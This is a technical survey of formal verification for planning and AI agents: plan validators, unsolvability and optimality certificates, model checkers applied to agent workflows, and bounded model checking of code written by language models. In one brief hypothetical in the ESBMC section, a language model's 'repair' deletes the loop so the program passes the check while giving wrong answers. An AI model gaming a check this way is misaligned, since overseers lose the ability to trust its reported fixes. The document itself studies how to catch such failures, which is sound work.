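A planner can show that a task is impossible by searching every reachable state without finding one that satisfies the goal. Suppose the road between A and B is closed. The truck can then be at D or A, p1 can be at D, at A or in the truck, and p2 stays at B. None of these six reachable states satisfies the goal, because p2 is never at A, so no plan exists.

A claim that no plan exists is harder to check than a plan, because there is nothing to execute, and planners do make mistakes. In *Formally Verified SAT-Based AI Planning*, Abdulaziz and Kurz (2023) tested a leading planner that converts the question of whether a plan of length n exists into a logical formula. They found that it sometimes wrongly reported that no such plan existed.

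One remedy is for the planner to produce a *certificate*, which is evidence that a separate and simpler program can check. Eriksson, Röger and Helmert (2017), in *Unsolvability Certificates for Classical Planning*, use a set of states S as the certificate. It has to meet three conditions:

- The starting state is in S.
- No goal state is in S.
- Every action that is applicable in a state in S leads to a state in S.

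By the third condition, no sequence of actions can leave S. Any plan would therefore end in S, which contains no goal states. Conversely, every impossible task has such a certificate, because the set of all reachable states qualifies.

The six states are enough for the truck example, but a short description of a larger set is often more useful. Let S be the set of all states in which the truck isn't at B and p2 isn't at A, at D or in the truck. S contains the starting state but no goal state. With the road closed, only five actions could lead out of S: loading p2 at A, B or D, and unloading it at A or D. None of these is possible from a state in S, because loading p2 at A or D requires p2 to be there, loading it at B requires the truck to be there, and unloading it requires p2 to be in the truck.

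The benefit is greater for larger tasks. With ten more packages to take from A to D, there would be 26,624 reachable states instead of six, but the same one-sentence description would prove that the task is impossible.

Eriksson and colleagues modified Fast Downward to write certificates, built a separate program to check them, and ran both on 702 impossible tasks. With one of its heuristics, the original planner proved 223 of the tasks impossible within 30 minutes each. The modified planner proved 191, and the checker confirmed 155 of those within four hours each. With another heuristic, the numbers were 212, 136 and 123. The prototype had not been optimised much, but the results show that writing and checking certificates takes extra computing resources.

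The time needed to check a certificate that a task is unsolvable grows only polynomially with the certificate's size, but the certificate may be exponentially larger than the task. Unless NP and PSPACE are equal, which few researchers expect, no format can provide short, easily checked certificates for every unsolvable task.

Even a certified "no plan" result applies only to the description the solver was given, which may, for example, omit an open road. *An LLM-Based Assistance System for Intuitive and Flexible Capability-Based Planning* (2026) describes a system that uses such failures to correct descriptions of factory equipment. When the solver finds no plan, it returns a set of conflicting requirements, and a language model proposes a change to remove the conflict. In two of five runs of one test case, the proposed change set the destination of a transport step to the workpiece's current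 location. The solver then found a plan, but the plan left out the transport that the user wanted. The system asks the user to approve each change, which gives them a chance to catch such mistakes.

### Proving that no cheaper plan exists

Taking p1 to D first and then fetching p2 gives a valid nine-step plan, which VAL accepts. To tell whether the plan is longer than necessary, we need to know the length of the shortest plan.

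The truck must drive from D to A to get anywhere, from A to B to reach p2, from B to A to deliver it, and from A to D to deliver p1. It must also load and unload each package. Every plan must include these eight different actions, so the eight-step plan from the introduction is as short as possible, and the nine-step plan is one step too long.

Optimal planners look for such proofs automatically. Many use the A* algorithm, which keeps a list of states it has found but not yet explored. For each state it computes

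f = g + h,

where g is the cost of reaching the state and h is a heuristic estimate of the remaining cost. A* always explores a state with the lowest f next. If h never overestimates, the first goal state that A* selects has the lowest possible cost, because every way of continuing from the other states on the list would cost at least as much.

A planner can get an estimate that is never too high by leaving out part of the task. If it ignores p1, delivering p2 takes five steps: two drives, loading, another drive and unloading. The full task therefore takes at least five. The planner can compute in advance the number of steps to the goal from every state of the simplified task and store the results in a table called a *pattern database*.

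Here, too, a certificate can reduce the need to trust the planner. Dold, Helmert and colleagues (2025), in *Pseudo-Boolean Proof Logging for Optimal Classical Planning*, extend the idea behind unsolvability certificates to costs. Their certificate describes a set of pairs (s, c), where s is a state and c the cost of reaching it. To prove that no plan costs less than B, the set has to meet these conditions:

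- It contains the starting state with cost 0.
- If it contains (s, c), and an action with cost k leads from s to s′ at a total cost below B, then it contains (s′, c + k).
- It contains no goal state with a cost below B.

If a plan cheaper than B existed, the set would contain each state along the plan, paired with the cost of reaching it. The last pair would contain a goal state and a cost below B, which the third condition forbids.

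For the truck, let d(s) be the number of steps in the shortest plan from s, and let the set contain every pair with c + d(s) ≥ 8. The starting state qualifies because d is 8 there. An action adds 1 to c and reduces d by at most 1, so the sum never falls. In a goal state d is 0, so c must be at least 8. The checker only has to confirm that the values of d meet the three conditions, regardless of where they came from or whether they are the true distances.

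Dold and colleagues write the certificates as *pseudo-Boolean constraints*, which are inequalities over variables that are 1 if a fact is true and 0 if it is false. The truck's goal, for example, becomes at(p1, D) + at(p2, A) ≥ 2. These constraints can handle both facts and costs, and VeriPB, a general-purpose proof checker, can process them. VAL confirms that the plan works and computes its cost, and the certificate proves that no plan has a lower cost. According to their mathematical analysis, writing the certificate multiplies the running time of A* by at most a constant when A* uses pattern databases or one other type of heuristic. They ran no experiments, so the size of that constant in practice is unknown.

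Frontier language models now rival planners at finding plans, but Corrêa and colleagues say planners still have a decisive advantage when the plan must be optimal. They know of no method based purely on text generation that can guarantee optimality.

### How far to trust the checker

Validators can have bugs too. Abdulaziz and Lammich (2018) point out that VAL is written in C++ with many optimisations for speed, which make it hard to see whether the code follows the official semantics of PDDL. INVAL, written in Common Lisp, follows the semantics more closely but is much slower.

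Abdulaziz and Lammich wrote a validator in Isabelle, a system for computer-checked proofs, and proved that it is correct for a formal definition of PDDL. Their definition of a valid plan is less than a quarter as long as the corresponding code in VAL, so a person can check it by reading it. According to Eriksson, Röger and Helmert (2020), this work revealed bugs in both VAL and INVAL in unusual cases. These bugs usually matter less than mistakes in the specification, but they matter more if a language model submits thousands of odd plans and the system keeps whatever passes.

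Checkers are small enough for this kind of proof to be practical. *ArriVAL* (Asai, 2021) provides a complete validator for classical plans in 941 lines. Verification of certificate checkers is less advanced but progressing. The goal of the master's thesis *Formalizing Unsolvability Certificates for Automated Planning in Lean 4* (2026) was to build a verified checker for claims that a planning problem is unsolvable, and the resulting validator is available as software. For optimality, *Formalization of Lower-Bound Certificates for Optimal Classical Planning* gives a computer-checked proof that the certificates of Dold and colleagues are sound. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek V4 Flash wrote this proof in 2026 with human guidance. Claude Fable 5 then formalised the rest of Dold and colleagues' paper with little human help, including the result that a finished run of A* yields a valid certificate.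 Isabelle checks every step, so the validity of these proofs doesn't depend on whether a person or a language model wrote them, but a person still has to confirm that the theorems state what they should.

### Choosing a tool

| Question | Suitable tool | Evidence for the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Does this plan work? | VAL, or a formally verified validator | The execution itself |
| Can the agent still reach the goal from here? | LAMA or another fast planner | A plan, which VAL can check |
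| Can this faulty plan be repaired? | LPG, with the faulty plan as its seed | A repaired plan, which VAL can check |
| Is the task impossible? | Fast Downward with an exhaustive search | An unsolvability certificate |
| Is there a cheaper plan? | An optimal planner, such as Fast Downward with A* and a heuristic that never overestimates | A cheaper plan, or a certificate that none exists |

A planner that runs out of time has not determined whether the task can be solved. In tests by Corrêa and colleagues, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved at least 13 sandwich-making tasks that the best planner had failed to solve within its limits. A system that relies on a planner should therefore treat "unknown" as a separate outcome, with a response decided in advance. For example, an agent about to take an irreversible step might stop and ask a person, while one that is only drafting a plan could carry on.

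The choice of check also depends on how often it has to run. Validation is fast enough to run on every candidate plan. An exhaustive search or a proof of optimality may take minutes or hours, so it makes more sense when a language model's answer is that a task is impossible, or when many agents will reuse the same plan.

### Where validators and planners stop

Classical planning assumes that the starting state is known. Suppose the dispatcher knows only that p2 is at A or at B. The eight-step plan works if p2 is at B, but fails at the third step if it is at A. A validator can detect this by executing the plan from each possible starting state, but with twenty packages that could each be in either of two places, there are more than a million such states. A useful plan would also have to include a check for p2 at A and a branch that determines whether the truck drives on, which a plain list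 of actions can't express.

Classical plans also do not model chance. VAL checks plans as if every action has its stated effect, so it accepts the eight-step plan without reporting the risk, even if drives between A and B sometimes fail. An agent can partly compensate by observing the result of each action and calling the planner again when something goes wrong.

Quantities that change continuously, such as the charge of a battery, are within VAL's range but not fully. Howey and colleagues extended it to such cases while working on operations for Beagle 2, a Mars lander. The difficulty is that a condition may have to hold throughout an interval, and checking the two ends isn't enough. They give the example

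t⁴ − 3t + 1 > 0 for 0 < t < 3.

The left side is 1 at the start and 73 at the end, but at t = 0.5 it is about −0.44. A validator must check whether the curve crosses zero anywhere between the start and the end, and for some functions no method reliably finds every crossing.

VAL therefore restricts what a description may contain. If no quantity's rate of change depends on the quantity itself, directly or through others, and the description doesn't divide by a changing quantity, then every value is a polynomial in time. The 2004 version could handle polynomials and some exponential functions. Howey and colleagues were also experimenting with numerical approximation, which covers more cases but introduces small errors. If a battery's charge comes very close to its limit, such an error could change whether VAL accepts the plan. Later versions of VAL also accept PDDL+, an extension of the language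 that can describe processes that run by themselves, such as a tank filling with water (King's College London, *VAL is 'The Automatic Validation Tool For PDDL, including PDDL3 and PDDL+'*).

Search time limits planners much more than validators. With twenty packages, the truck task has about 80 billion states, but LAMA would probably still find a plan quickly because a good heuristic lets it skip almost all of them. To prove that no plan exists or that a plan is optimal, a planner has to account for every state, either by visiting it or by using a general argument that covers many states at once. Without such an argument, the proof may be infeasible even when a valid plan is easy to find.

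## Checking plans and agent workflows with model checkers

The nine-step truck plan from the introduction, which delivers p1 first, passes a plan validator but breaks the rule that the truck must not load p1 until p2 has arrived at A. A model checker can test rules like this about the order of events, even on a workflow with branches and loops, which may run in many different ways.

### Searching for a violation

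A model checker looks for a behaviour that breaks the rule. If an exhaustive search finds none, the rule holds. The method has four steps:

1. Turn the plan or workflow into a transition system.
2. Negate the rule and convert the negation into an *automaton*, a small machine that reads the states one at a time and detects a violation.
3. Combine the two. Each state of the combined system is a pair: a state of the workflow and a position of the automaton.
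4. Search all the pairs that the workflow can reach from the start. If one of them marks a violation, the path to it is a counterexample.

For the truck rule, the automaton needs three positions: waiting, satisfied and broken. It starts in "waiting" and moves to "satisfied" if it reads a state in which p2 is at A. If it reads a state in which p1 is in the truck before that happens, it moves to "broken". It never leaves "satisfied" or "broken". On the nine-step plan, it detects the violation at step 2:

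| Step | Action | State afterwards | Automaton |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (start) | truck at D, p1 at A, p2 at B | waiting |
| 1 | drive(D, A) | truck at A, p1 at A, p2 at B | waiting |
| 2 | load(p1, A) | truck at A, p1 in truck, p2 at B | broken |

On the eight-step plan, the automaton waits until step 5, when the truck unloads p2 at A. It then enters the "satisfied" state, so loading p1 at step 6 does not cause a violation.

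Now suppose a controller may choose any applicable action at each step. A breadth-first search checks all one-action behaviours before any two-action ones, and it finds the two-action counterexample from the introduction. If a programmer then changes the controller so that it can load p1 only when p2 is at A, the combined system has 48 reachable pairs. None of them is "broken", so the truck will never load p1 too early, no matter how many actions it takes.

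### What changes when a plan ends

The corrected controller could still drive back and forth forever without delivering p2. Whether this breaks the rule depends on whether "until" requires the awaited event to happen. The operator U requires it, while its weak version, W, also allows the condition to hold forever without the event. If the truck rule only prohibits having p1 in the truck before p2 is at A, ¬in(p1) W at(p2, A) is enough. With U, the rule also requires p2 to be delivered, and the counterexample is a loop in which the truck starts at D and drives to A and back forever.

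Temporal logic originally described systems that run indefinitely, but a plan has a last step, so the checker needs a rule for conditions that are still pending when the plan ends. Suppose the two-step plan "drive to A, drive to B" ends before the awaited event p2 occurs. The plan fails under U ("until") but passes under W ("weak until"). *Injecting Finiteness to Prove Completeness for Finite Linear Temporal Logic* (2021) defines W on finite sequences as requiring a condition to hold until the awaited event occurs or the sequence ends.

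Rules about the next state raise a similar question. Suppose the truck must leave D in the step after p1 arrives there. The eight-step plan ends when p1 arrives, so there is no next state. The rule fails if it is written with a "strong next" operator and passes if it is written with a "weak next" operator.

Some familiar formulas also change meaning on finite plans. On an infinite behaviour, □◇at(truck, D) means that the truck returns to D again and again, but on a finite plan it means only that the truck finishes at D. In 2013, De Giacomo and Vardi showed in *Linear Temporal Logic and Linear Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces* that temporal logic on finite sequences can express less than it appears to.

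SPIN and NuSMV work with infinite behaviours, so people often model a plan's end by repeating its last state forever. This gives the same verdict as the finite semantics for rules about facts that use only "always", "eventually" and "until", but it can give a different one for rules with "next".

### Why branching workflows gain more

For a fixed list of steps, a model checker adds little. A validator can execute the plan and update the automaton after each step, which takes a single pass. (The same automaton can also check an agent's actions while it runs.)

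A workflow with choices is harder to test because twenty yes-or-no decisions in a row create more than a million possible paths. But if the two branches rejoin after each decision, the workflow has only about 60 nodes, and combining it with a three-position automaton gives fewer than 200 pairs of node and position. The search needs to visit each pair only once, because what can happen next depends on the pair, not on how the workflow reached it. The search also follows every branch wherever a language model makes the choice, so the result doesn't depend on predicting what the model will choose.

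*Agentproof* (Xavier, Jolly et al., 2026) applies this method to agent workflows. The tool reads a workflow from code written for one of four agent frameworks (LangGraph, CrewAI, AutoGen or Google ADK) and builds a graph whose nodes are steps such as a language model call, a tool call or a human approval. It runs six checks for faults in the graph itself, such as steps that lead nowhere, and then combines the graph with automata that represent rules about the order of steps.

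Xavier and colleagues tested the tool on 18 workflows of their own, each with 5 to 12 nodes, in which they had deliberately included some typical mistakes. Five had structural defects. In one that handled email, the step that drafted replies to normal-priority messages had no link to the sending step, so those replies would never go out. Ten workflows had no human approval step, though some of them performed low-risk tasks that arguably didn't need one. The test shows that the tool can find such faults, but not how common they are in practice.

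They also wrote 15 rules about order and compared the exhaustive search with ten random runs of each workflow. The search found the violations the runs had revealed and one more, an email draft without human review. No combination of a workflow and a rule needed more than 24 pairs. The structural checks took about a tenth of a second even on an artificial graph with 5,000 nodes.

A clean result from Agentproof depends on several details:

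- The tool recognises human approval steps in LangGraph by looking for the word "human" in their names. It would mistake a step called "manager sign-off" for a language model call.
- By default, it checks only that a human approval step exists somewhere. An optional check tests whether every path to a sensitive tool passes through one.
- According to the paper's appendix, the rule "if a happens, b must follow" is broken only if a happens again before b. A run that drafts an email and then stops without a review would pass, which is hard to square with the missing review that the search reported.
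- One example rule says that approval must follow deployment. A workflow that deploys first and asks for approval later satisfies it. Requiring approval first would take a rule like the truck's: no deployment until approval.

The search can also raise false alarms because it follows every link in the graph, even when this combines choices that could never occur together. Xavier and colleagues didn't measure how often this happens.

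Choices multiply faster when several agents work at once. Three agents that take ten steps each can interleave them in about 5.6 trillion ways, but if the agents share no data, a model checker has to check only 1,331 combinations of their positions. In *TraceFix*, Xia, Li and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6 write coordination protocols for 48 tasks, most of which involved three to seven agents sharing resources or exchanging messages. The model checker TLC searched the protocols for deadlocks, in which no agent can continue, and for related faults such as unread messages.

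Thirty of the protocols passed at the first attempt. The language model revised the others using TLC's counterexamples, and all of them passed within four revisions. In a typical counterexample, a coordinating agent stopped after receiving the expected number of messages. If a tool call failed and another agent had to resend its message, the coordinator was no longer running to receive it. Testing could easily miss this fault, because it appears only when a tool fails at the wrong moment.

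Xia and colleagues then ran agents on 15 simulated tasks. The share of runs that got stuck was 31.1 per cent with a protocol that hadn't passed TLC's check and 14.1 per cent with one that had. Some runs still got stuck partly because TLC had checked the protocol and not the agents, which received the protocol in their prompts and sometimes took its steps in the wrong order.

### When a language model writes the formal model

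Agentproof gets its model from code. A plan in ordinary language first has to be translated into a formal model, often by a language model.

In *Bridging LLM Planning Agents and Formal Methods* (2025), Ramani, Tawosi and colleagues gave GPT-5 English descriptions of tasks and plans from PlanBench. GPT-5 wrote a NuSMV model of each plan, using true-or-false variables for the facts and a counter for the current step. It also wrote a rule requiring that the goal eventually hold. NuSMV then checked the model against the rule.

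GPT-5 combined with NuSMV reached an F1 score of 96.3 per cent, a measure that combines precision (99.4 per cent of the plans it accepted were valid) and recall (it accepted 93.3 per cent of the valid plans). The score leaves out the 6.9 per cent of plans for which the system gave no verdict, usually because the NuSMV code had errors. If we count those as failures, the system judged about 89 per cent of all plans correctly. When Ramani and colleagues asked GPT-5 whether each plan was valid, without using NuSMV, it was right 99.6 per cent of the time and took about a third as long.

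The F1 score therefore mostly measures GPT-5's translation. NuSMV searches exhaustively, but it can't detect a precondition that GPT-5 has left out, and Ramani and colleagues found models that passed without fully reflecting the original plan. PlanBench's tasks come with PDDL descriptions, so a plan validator could have checked every plan exactly. Translation makes more sense when no such description exists, but the translation itself then needs to be checked.

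One option is to have separate agents write the plan and the rule it is checked against. *As You Wish* (Zuzuárregui and Carpin, 2026) describes such a system for farm robots. One Claude Sonnet 4 agent turns a request into a mission plan, and another turns the same request into a temporal logic formula. The agents share only the number of tasks they found in the request, to keep their errors independent. A program called Spot generates example behaviours that satisfy the formula, and GPT-5 judges whether they match the request. An ordinary program then converts the plan into Promela, SPIN's input language, and SPIN checks it against the formula. If any of these checks fails, the system sends the error back to one of the agents, with at most ten retries per mission.

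Zuzuárregui and Carpin tried 14 requests five times each. An attempt counted as a success if the models agreed, SPIN found no violation, and the mission matched the user's intent.

| Type of request | Successful attempts | Conflicts detected | Conflicts resolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit wording | 24 of 25 | 6 | 5 |
| Vaguer wording | 19 of 25 | 10 | 5 |
| Requests from farmers | 20 of 20 | 0 | 0 |

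The vaguer requests used words such as "low" instead of "less than 30°C". The farmers' requests contained no conditional steps, which may explain why they caused no conflicts.

The two agents can agree and still share an error or both miss a rule. One farmer asked for a 300-foot row in a field of about 285 by 275 feet, which would have taken the robot over the boundary. The results list a 300-foot planting mission as successful in all five attempts. SPIN flags leaving the field only if the formula forbids it. The system's formulas can't contain "always", because they have to be checkable on a finite run, but they could require the robot to stay inside the field until the mission is finished.

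Another option is to ask the user to check the rules. *VeriPlan* (Lee, Porfirio and colleagues, 2025) presents a planning assistant for everyday tasks such as cooking several dishes at once. GPT-4 proposes a plan, extracts rules from the user's request and translates both into the language of the model checker PRISM. The user sees each rule in plain English and can confirm or correct it before PRISM checks the plan. If the plan breaks a rule, GPT-4 is told which one and tries again, up to three plans in total.

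Twelve people used the full system and three reduced versions. They rated the full system significantly higher than GPT-4 alone for output quality, usefulness and satisfaction, but not for ease of use. When participants couldn't correct the rules, five gave up after at most two attempts. The study measured people's opinions, not how many plans were correct.

Two features of VeriPlan also weaken its verdicts. Users can set how strictly each rule applies, and the system then checks a random sample of the rules in which the less strict ones are less likely to appear. A plan can therefore pass without any check against a rule set to 50 per cent. And because users confirm the English version of a rule, they may not notice a mistake in the formula. VeriPlan's template for "don't brown the meatballs until the ingredients are mixed" is

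□(¬brown U mixing).

The □ means the condition must hold at every moment. If "mixing" is true only while someone is mixing, this formula rejects a plan that mixes the ingredients and then browns the meatballs.

### Checking probabilities

If actions can fail, a violation is almost always possible, and it is more useful to know how likely it is. A probabilistic model checker takes a model that gives the probability of each outcome and computes the probability that a rule holds. The requirement

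P≥0.95[◇(at(p1, D) ∧ at(p2, A))]

means that the truck must deliver both packages with a probability of at least 0.95.

Suppose that each load works with probability 0.9, that the truck tries once more if a load fails, and that nothing else can go wrong. Then

P(one load succeeds) = 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.99,
P(both loads succeed) = 0.99² ≈ 0.980.

The plan meets a requirement of 0.95 but not one of 0.99. Allowing a second retry would raise the probability to about 0.998, which meets both.

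The verdict is reliable only if these numbers are accurate. If the true chance of a successful load is below about 0.84, the plan with one retry no longer meets the 0.95 requirement. The calculation also assumes that the attempts are independent. If a load fails because the package is too heavy, trying again won't help, and the plan's probability of success is only 0.81.

If the agent can choose whether to retry, the model is a Markov decision process, and the checker can compute the lowest and highest probabilities over all policies, or ways of choosing. Here they are 0.81 if the agent never retries and 0.980 if it always does. A guarantee that covers anything the agent might do must use the lower number. Fixing a policy removes the choices and leaves a *Markov chain*, in which each state has set probabilities for what comes next. *Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large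 Language Models* (2025) describes this step for the model checker Storm.

In *Reusable LLM-Based Plans with Probabilistic Guarantees for Self-Adaptive Systems*, Arya, Mora and colleagues (2026) used PRISM to check controllers written by language models. Each controller is a list of rules, such as "move closer to the next goal, unless the move risks a collision". In one test, a robot has to visit three goals on a grid in order. Each move works with probability 0.7, and otherwise the robot slips to one side. The robot must reach each goal with probability at least 0.8, and avoid a moving obstacle on the way to each goal with probability at least 0.7.

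Claude Haiku 5.5 wrote the rule lists using a few small grids, and PRISM then checked them on new grids, most of them larger. The lists met every requirement on 91 per cent of randomly generated grids, compared with 77 per cent for controllers trained by reinforcement learning. When a list fails, the check reveals this before the robot starts, so the system can look for another controller. Checking a stored list took a median of 2.7 seconds, while producing a new one took about 13 minutes.

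PRISM calculates these probabilities by repeated approximation, so a result very close to the threshold could be wrong. Arya and colleagues therefore had PRISM compute lower and upper bounds for each probability, and accepted a list only if the less favourable bound met the requirement.

### Keeping the search manageable

Each additional package, agent or message queue multiplies the number of states. Exhaustive search becomes impractical when there are too many, as in the truck task with twenty packages.

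Most of the detail in a model is often irrelevant to the rule being checked. The truck rule mentions only p1 and p2, so a simplified model can ignore where the other eighteen packages are and record only whether one of them is in the truck. This reduces the number of states from about 80 billion to 72. The simplified model lets the truck load or unload one of those eighteen packages anywhere, so it allows everything the full model allows and some things the full model doesn't. If the rule holds in the simplified model, it therefore also holds in the full one. A counterexample may be a false alarm, so it has to be checked against the full model.

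Checking only what the candidate would do can help as well. Arya and colleagues also tested their method on the game Pac-Man. For games of length 100, PRISM couldn't build the full model, but it could check the part that remained under a particular rule list, which had 14.1 million states. (The rule list failed, as every controller did on the longest games.)

Another remedy is to limit the length of the behaviours. In *bounded model checking*, which NuSMV supports and which other tools apply to source code, the checker builds the formula

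Init(s₀) ∧ Trans(s₀, s₁) ∧ … ∧ Trans(sₖ₋₁, sₖ) ∧ ¬φ(s₀, …, sₖ).

The formula is true for a sequence of states that begins in a starting state, takes k possible steps and breaks the rule φ. A SAT solver, a program that looks for values that make a logical formula true, then searches for such a sequence. For the original truck controller and the rule with W, it finds none for k = 0 or 1 but finds one for k = 2. If the solver finds nothing, this shows only that the rule holds up to the length tested. That is enough for a fixed plan of k steps, but a workflow with loops can run for longer.

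Xia and colleagues limited the number of unread messages in each queue, usually to three. TLC reports any behaviour that would exceed this limit as a violation, so no fault is missed because of it. The final check of each protocol took less than a minute, even with 7.7 million states. Some earlier versions had exceeded the time limit. The repairs included simplifying how agents retry in the model, while the running agents kept the full behaviour, so the guarantee covers only what the simplified protocol allows.

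### When to use SPIN, NuSMV or PRISM

| Tool | Suitable for | Example question |
|---|---|---|
| SPIN | Several agents or processes that exchange messages | Can two agents end up waiting for each other? |
| NuSMV | Workflows that depend on many true-or-false conditions | Can the agent always still reach a safe stopping point? |
| PRISM | Actions that fail with known or estimated probabilities | Will the delivery succeed at least 95 per cent of the time? |

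SPIN examines states one at a time and can skip many interleavings that differ only in the order of unrelated steps. NuSMV can represent large sets of states with a compact logical description, which helps when a model has many independent conditions. NuSMV also accepts rules about what remains possible, like the example in the table. Linear temporal logic, the logic used so far, can't express that rule because it describes one behaviour at a time. For probabilistic models, Storm is an alternative to PRISM. *Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm* (Volk, Heck and colleagues, 2026) shows how to use it from Python.

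Someone usually has to write the model by hand. Xavier and colleagues needed about 60 lines of Promela for an email workflow with eight nodes, so a tool that extracts the model from code can save a lot of work if the workflow changes often. PRISM needs a probability for every uncertain outcome. If nobody can estimate the probabilities, it is better to model each failure as a possible branch in SPIN or NuSMV and check that the agent never breaks the rule, whichever actions fail.

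## Checking programs that a language model writes

Testing a program on some inputs doesn't guarantee that it works on others. A model checker can search more thoroughly, but a program usually has too many states to list. Two 32-bit integers alone have about 18 quintillion combinations of values. Checkers for program code therefore often use bounded model checking, which uses a solver to do the search.

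### Searching for an input that breaks the program

Suppose a language model writes this C code to find the first position of the value x in an array a of n elements, where n is between 1 and 1,000.

```c
int i = 0;
while (a[i] != x)
    i = i + 1;
```

If x isn't in the array, the loop runs past the end. To find this fault, a bounded model checker unrolls the loop by copying its body k times, with a fresh version of each variable in each copy (i₀, i₁, and so on). It then combines the unrolled code with the negation of the rule that every read stays inside the array. It passes the resulting formula to an SMT solver, a SAT solver extended with arithmetic and arrays.

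For the second read, the formula is

1 ≤ n ≤ 1000 ∧ i₀ = 0 ∧ a[i₀] ≠ x ∧ i₁ = i₀ + 1 ∧ ¬(0 ≤ i₁ < n).

One solution is n = 1, a[0] = 7 and x = 5. On this input the program compares 7 with 5 and, because they differ, reads a[1], which doesn't exist. The language model receives the input and the failing line, and might change the loop condition to `i < n && a[i] != x`. With this change, the second read also requires i₁ < n, which contradicts the end of the formula, so the solver finds no solution.

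ESBMC is a bounded model checker for C and several other languages, and ESBMC-AI connects it to a language model. The language model receives the source code, the broken rule, the stack trace and the counterexample, and proposes a repair. ESBMC then checks the repair, and the process repeats if it finds another violation. Dantas, Cordeiro and Junior (2026), in *ESBMC*, report that this repaired up to 80 per cent of buffer overflows and faulty pointer accesses. Cordeiro is ESBMC's lead developer, and the result comes from the group's own work.

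Passing the check shows only that a repair meets the rule ESBMC checked. If the language model deleted the loop and made the program always return 0, the program would never read outside the array, but it would usually give the wrong position.

In *Decalage* (2026), which examines code from small language models, ESBMC checked each function separately and allowed any arguments. A violation therefore shows that some input breaks the function, but the rest of the program may never supply that input. For instance, the repaired loop fails if a caller passes n = 5 with an array of three elements. ESBMC also timed out on some functions and couldn't process others, and neither outcome counts as a pass.

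Stating the conditions that each function's arguments must meet can prevent such false alarms. In the BMC-Agent system, language model agents propose these conditions and a bounded model checker tests the code against them. The conditions need checking too, because it is only safe to assume that n is the array's length if every caller passes that length as n.

### Extending the result beyond the limit

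With k = 10, the checker covers at most ten passes through the loop. Suppose the language model had declared i as an 8-bit integer, which holds values from −128 to 127. On ordinary machines, i wraps around to −128 after 128 passes, and the program then tries to read a[−128]. A check with k = 10 would accept this program, because it is a sound verifier only for "no bad read in the first ten passes".

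Since n is at most 1,000, setting k to 1,000 would settle the question here. But a larger k produces a larger formula, and many loops have no fixed maximum number of iterations.

A *loop invariant* can remove the limit. It is a condition that holds before the loop starts and that every pass preserves. For the repaired loop with an ordinary integer i, the condition 0 ≤ i ≤ n is an invariant:

- Before the loop, i = 0 and n ≥ 1, so the condition holds.
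- If the condition holds and the loop continues, then i < n, so 0 ≤ i + 1 ≤ n.

The condition therefore holds after any number of passes. The program reads a[i] only when i < n, so every read is inside the array. For the 8-bit version, the second step fails, and the solver can return i = 127 and n = 200 as a counterexample without working through 128 passes.

ESBMC uses *k-induction*, a generalisation of induction that assumes the rule held for k passes in a row and tries to prove it for the next. The rule alone is sometimes too weak an assumption for this proof. Suppose the loop also advances a second counter, j, and reads b[j] from another array of n elements. Both counters start at 0, so i and j are always equal, but this equality isn't written in the code. The solver must then check impossible states such as i = 4 and j = 9 with n = 10, from which the next pass reads b[10], past the end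 of the array.

A language model can suggest the missing invariant, i = j. ESBMC checks each suggestion, adds the valid ones to the proof and returns the others for revision. A wrong suggestion wastes time but can't lead to a false proof. According to Dantas, Cordeiro and Junior, Lemur, a system in which a language model proposes intermediate conditions like these, solved 107 tasks from a software verification competition, while ESBMC alone solved 68. On a set of 47 hard tasks, Lemur solved 25 and ESBMC solved one.

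### Checking a design in TLA+

Some faults come from a system's design, particularly when several processes run at once. TLA+ is a language for describing such designs, and TLC is its model checker. Xia and colleagues used TLC to check their agents' coordination protocols.

Suppose several workers take jobs from a shared list. A worker first reads the number of the next free job, then starts that job and moves the number on by one. In TLA+, the first of these actions could be:

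```
Read(w) == /\ seen[w] = 0
           /\ seen' = [seen EXCEPT ![w] = next]
           /\ UNCHANGED <<next, started>>
```

The first line is a precondition that worker w hasn't read a job number yet. The second line copies the next free number into the worker's memory. The prime marks the value after the step. The third line leaves everything else unchanged.

If the rule is that no two workers may start the same job, TLC finds a violation after four steps:

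| Step | Action | Next free job |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Worker A reads job 1 | 1 |
| 2 | Worker B reads job 1 | 1 |
| 3 | Worker A starts job 1 | 2 |
| 4 | Worker B starts job 1 | 2 |

Combining reading and starting into a single step fixes the design, and TLC then finds no violation. The search has to be finite, so the engineer chooses a size, such as three workers and ten jobs. A pass means that no order of events at that size causes a violation.

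TLC checks only the design, not the program that implements it. If a language model then writes code that reads the job number in one database query and updates it in another, the old fault returns even though the design passed.

Language models can also work in the other direction, from existing code to a formal description. Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code at Anthropic, had Claude Opus 5.5 formalise a software library in Lean, a programming language with a built-in proof checker, and sometimes in TLA+. This led to 16 proposed code changes that fixed bugs, including race conditions like the one above. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, accept these results but say that such a run doesn't establish that the code is correct. Developers can confirm a suspected bug in the code itself, so a false alarm caused by an inaccurate description mostly wastes time. However, an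 inaccurate description can also let a check pass when the code still has a bug.

Those descriptions are often inaccurate. Tolmach and Klaus cite SysMoBench, a benchmark in which language models write TLA+ for real systems. Claude had to describe how the database Etcd implements Raft, a protocol that keeps several servers in agreement, and it essentially reproduced the specification from the original Raft paper. That specification passed every check but had little to do with Etcd. A model's description of another system, ZooKeeper, kept old votes that the real code overwrites. Frontier models scored nearly 100 per cent on syntax but about 46 per cent on agreement with the code.

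### Proving that a program always finds a plan

A language model can also write a program that produces plans. For deliveries with a single truck, the program might fetch each package in turn and take it to its destination. Running the program takes almost no compute, and a plan validator can check each plan it produces, but these checks don't show whether the program will fail on the next task. If the program doesn't handle the case where the truck starts with a package on board, it can still pass any number of tests in which the truck starts empty.

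Earlier work had produced Python programs that solved every test task in 14 domains, but people had to analyse the programs by hand to find out whether they solved all possible tasks. In September 2026, Stein and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol write both the program and a proof in Lean. The proof has to establish that, for every starting state s and goal g,

Valid(s, g) → Applicable(solve(s, g), s) ∧ Goal(run(solve(s, g), s), g).

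Here solve is the program, and solve(s, g) is the plan it returns. A plan validator checks the part after the arrow for a single task, and the theorem extends it to infinitely many tasks.

A "valid" task satisfies constraints that people wrote. In the Spanner domain, someone walks along a one-way path, collects spanners and tightens nuts at the end. Each spanner works only once. The constraints require at least as many spanners as nuts and rule out loops in the path. Without constraints like these, some tasks would have no solution and the theorem would be false.

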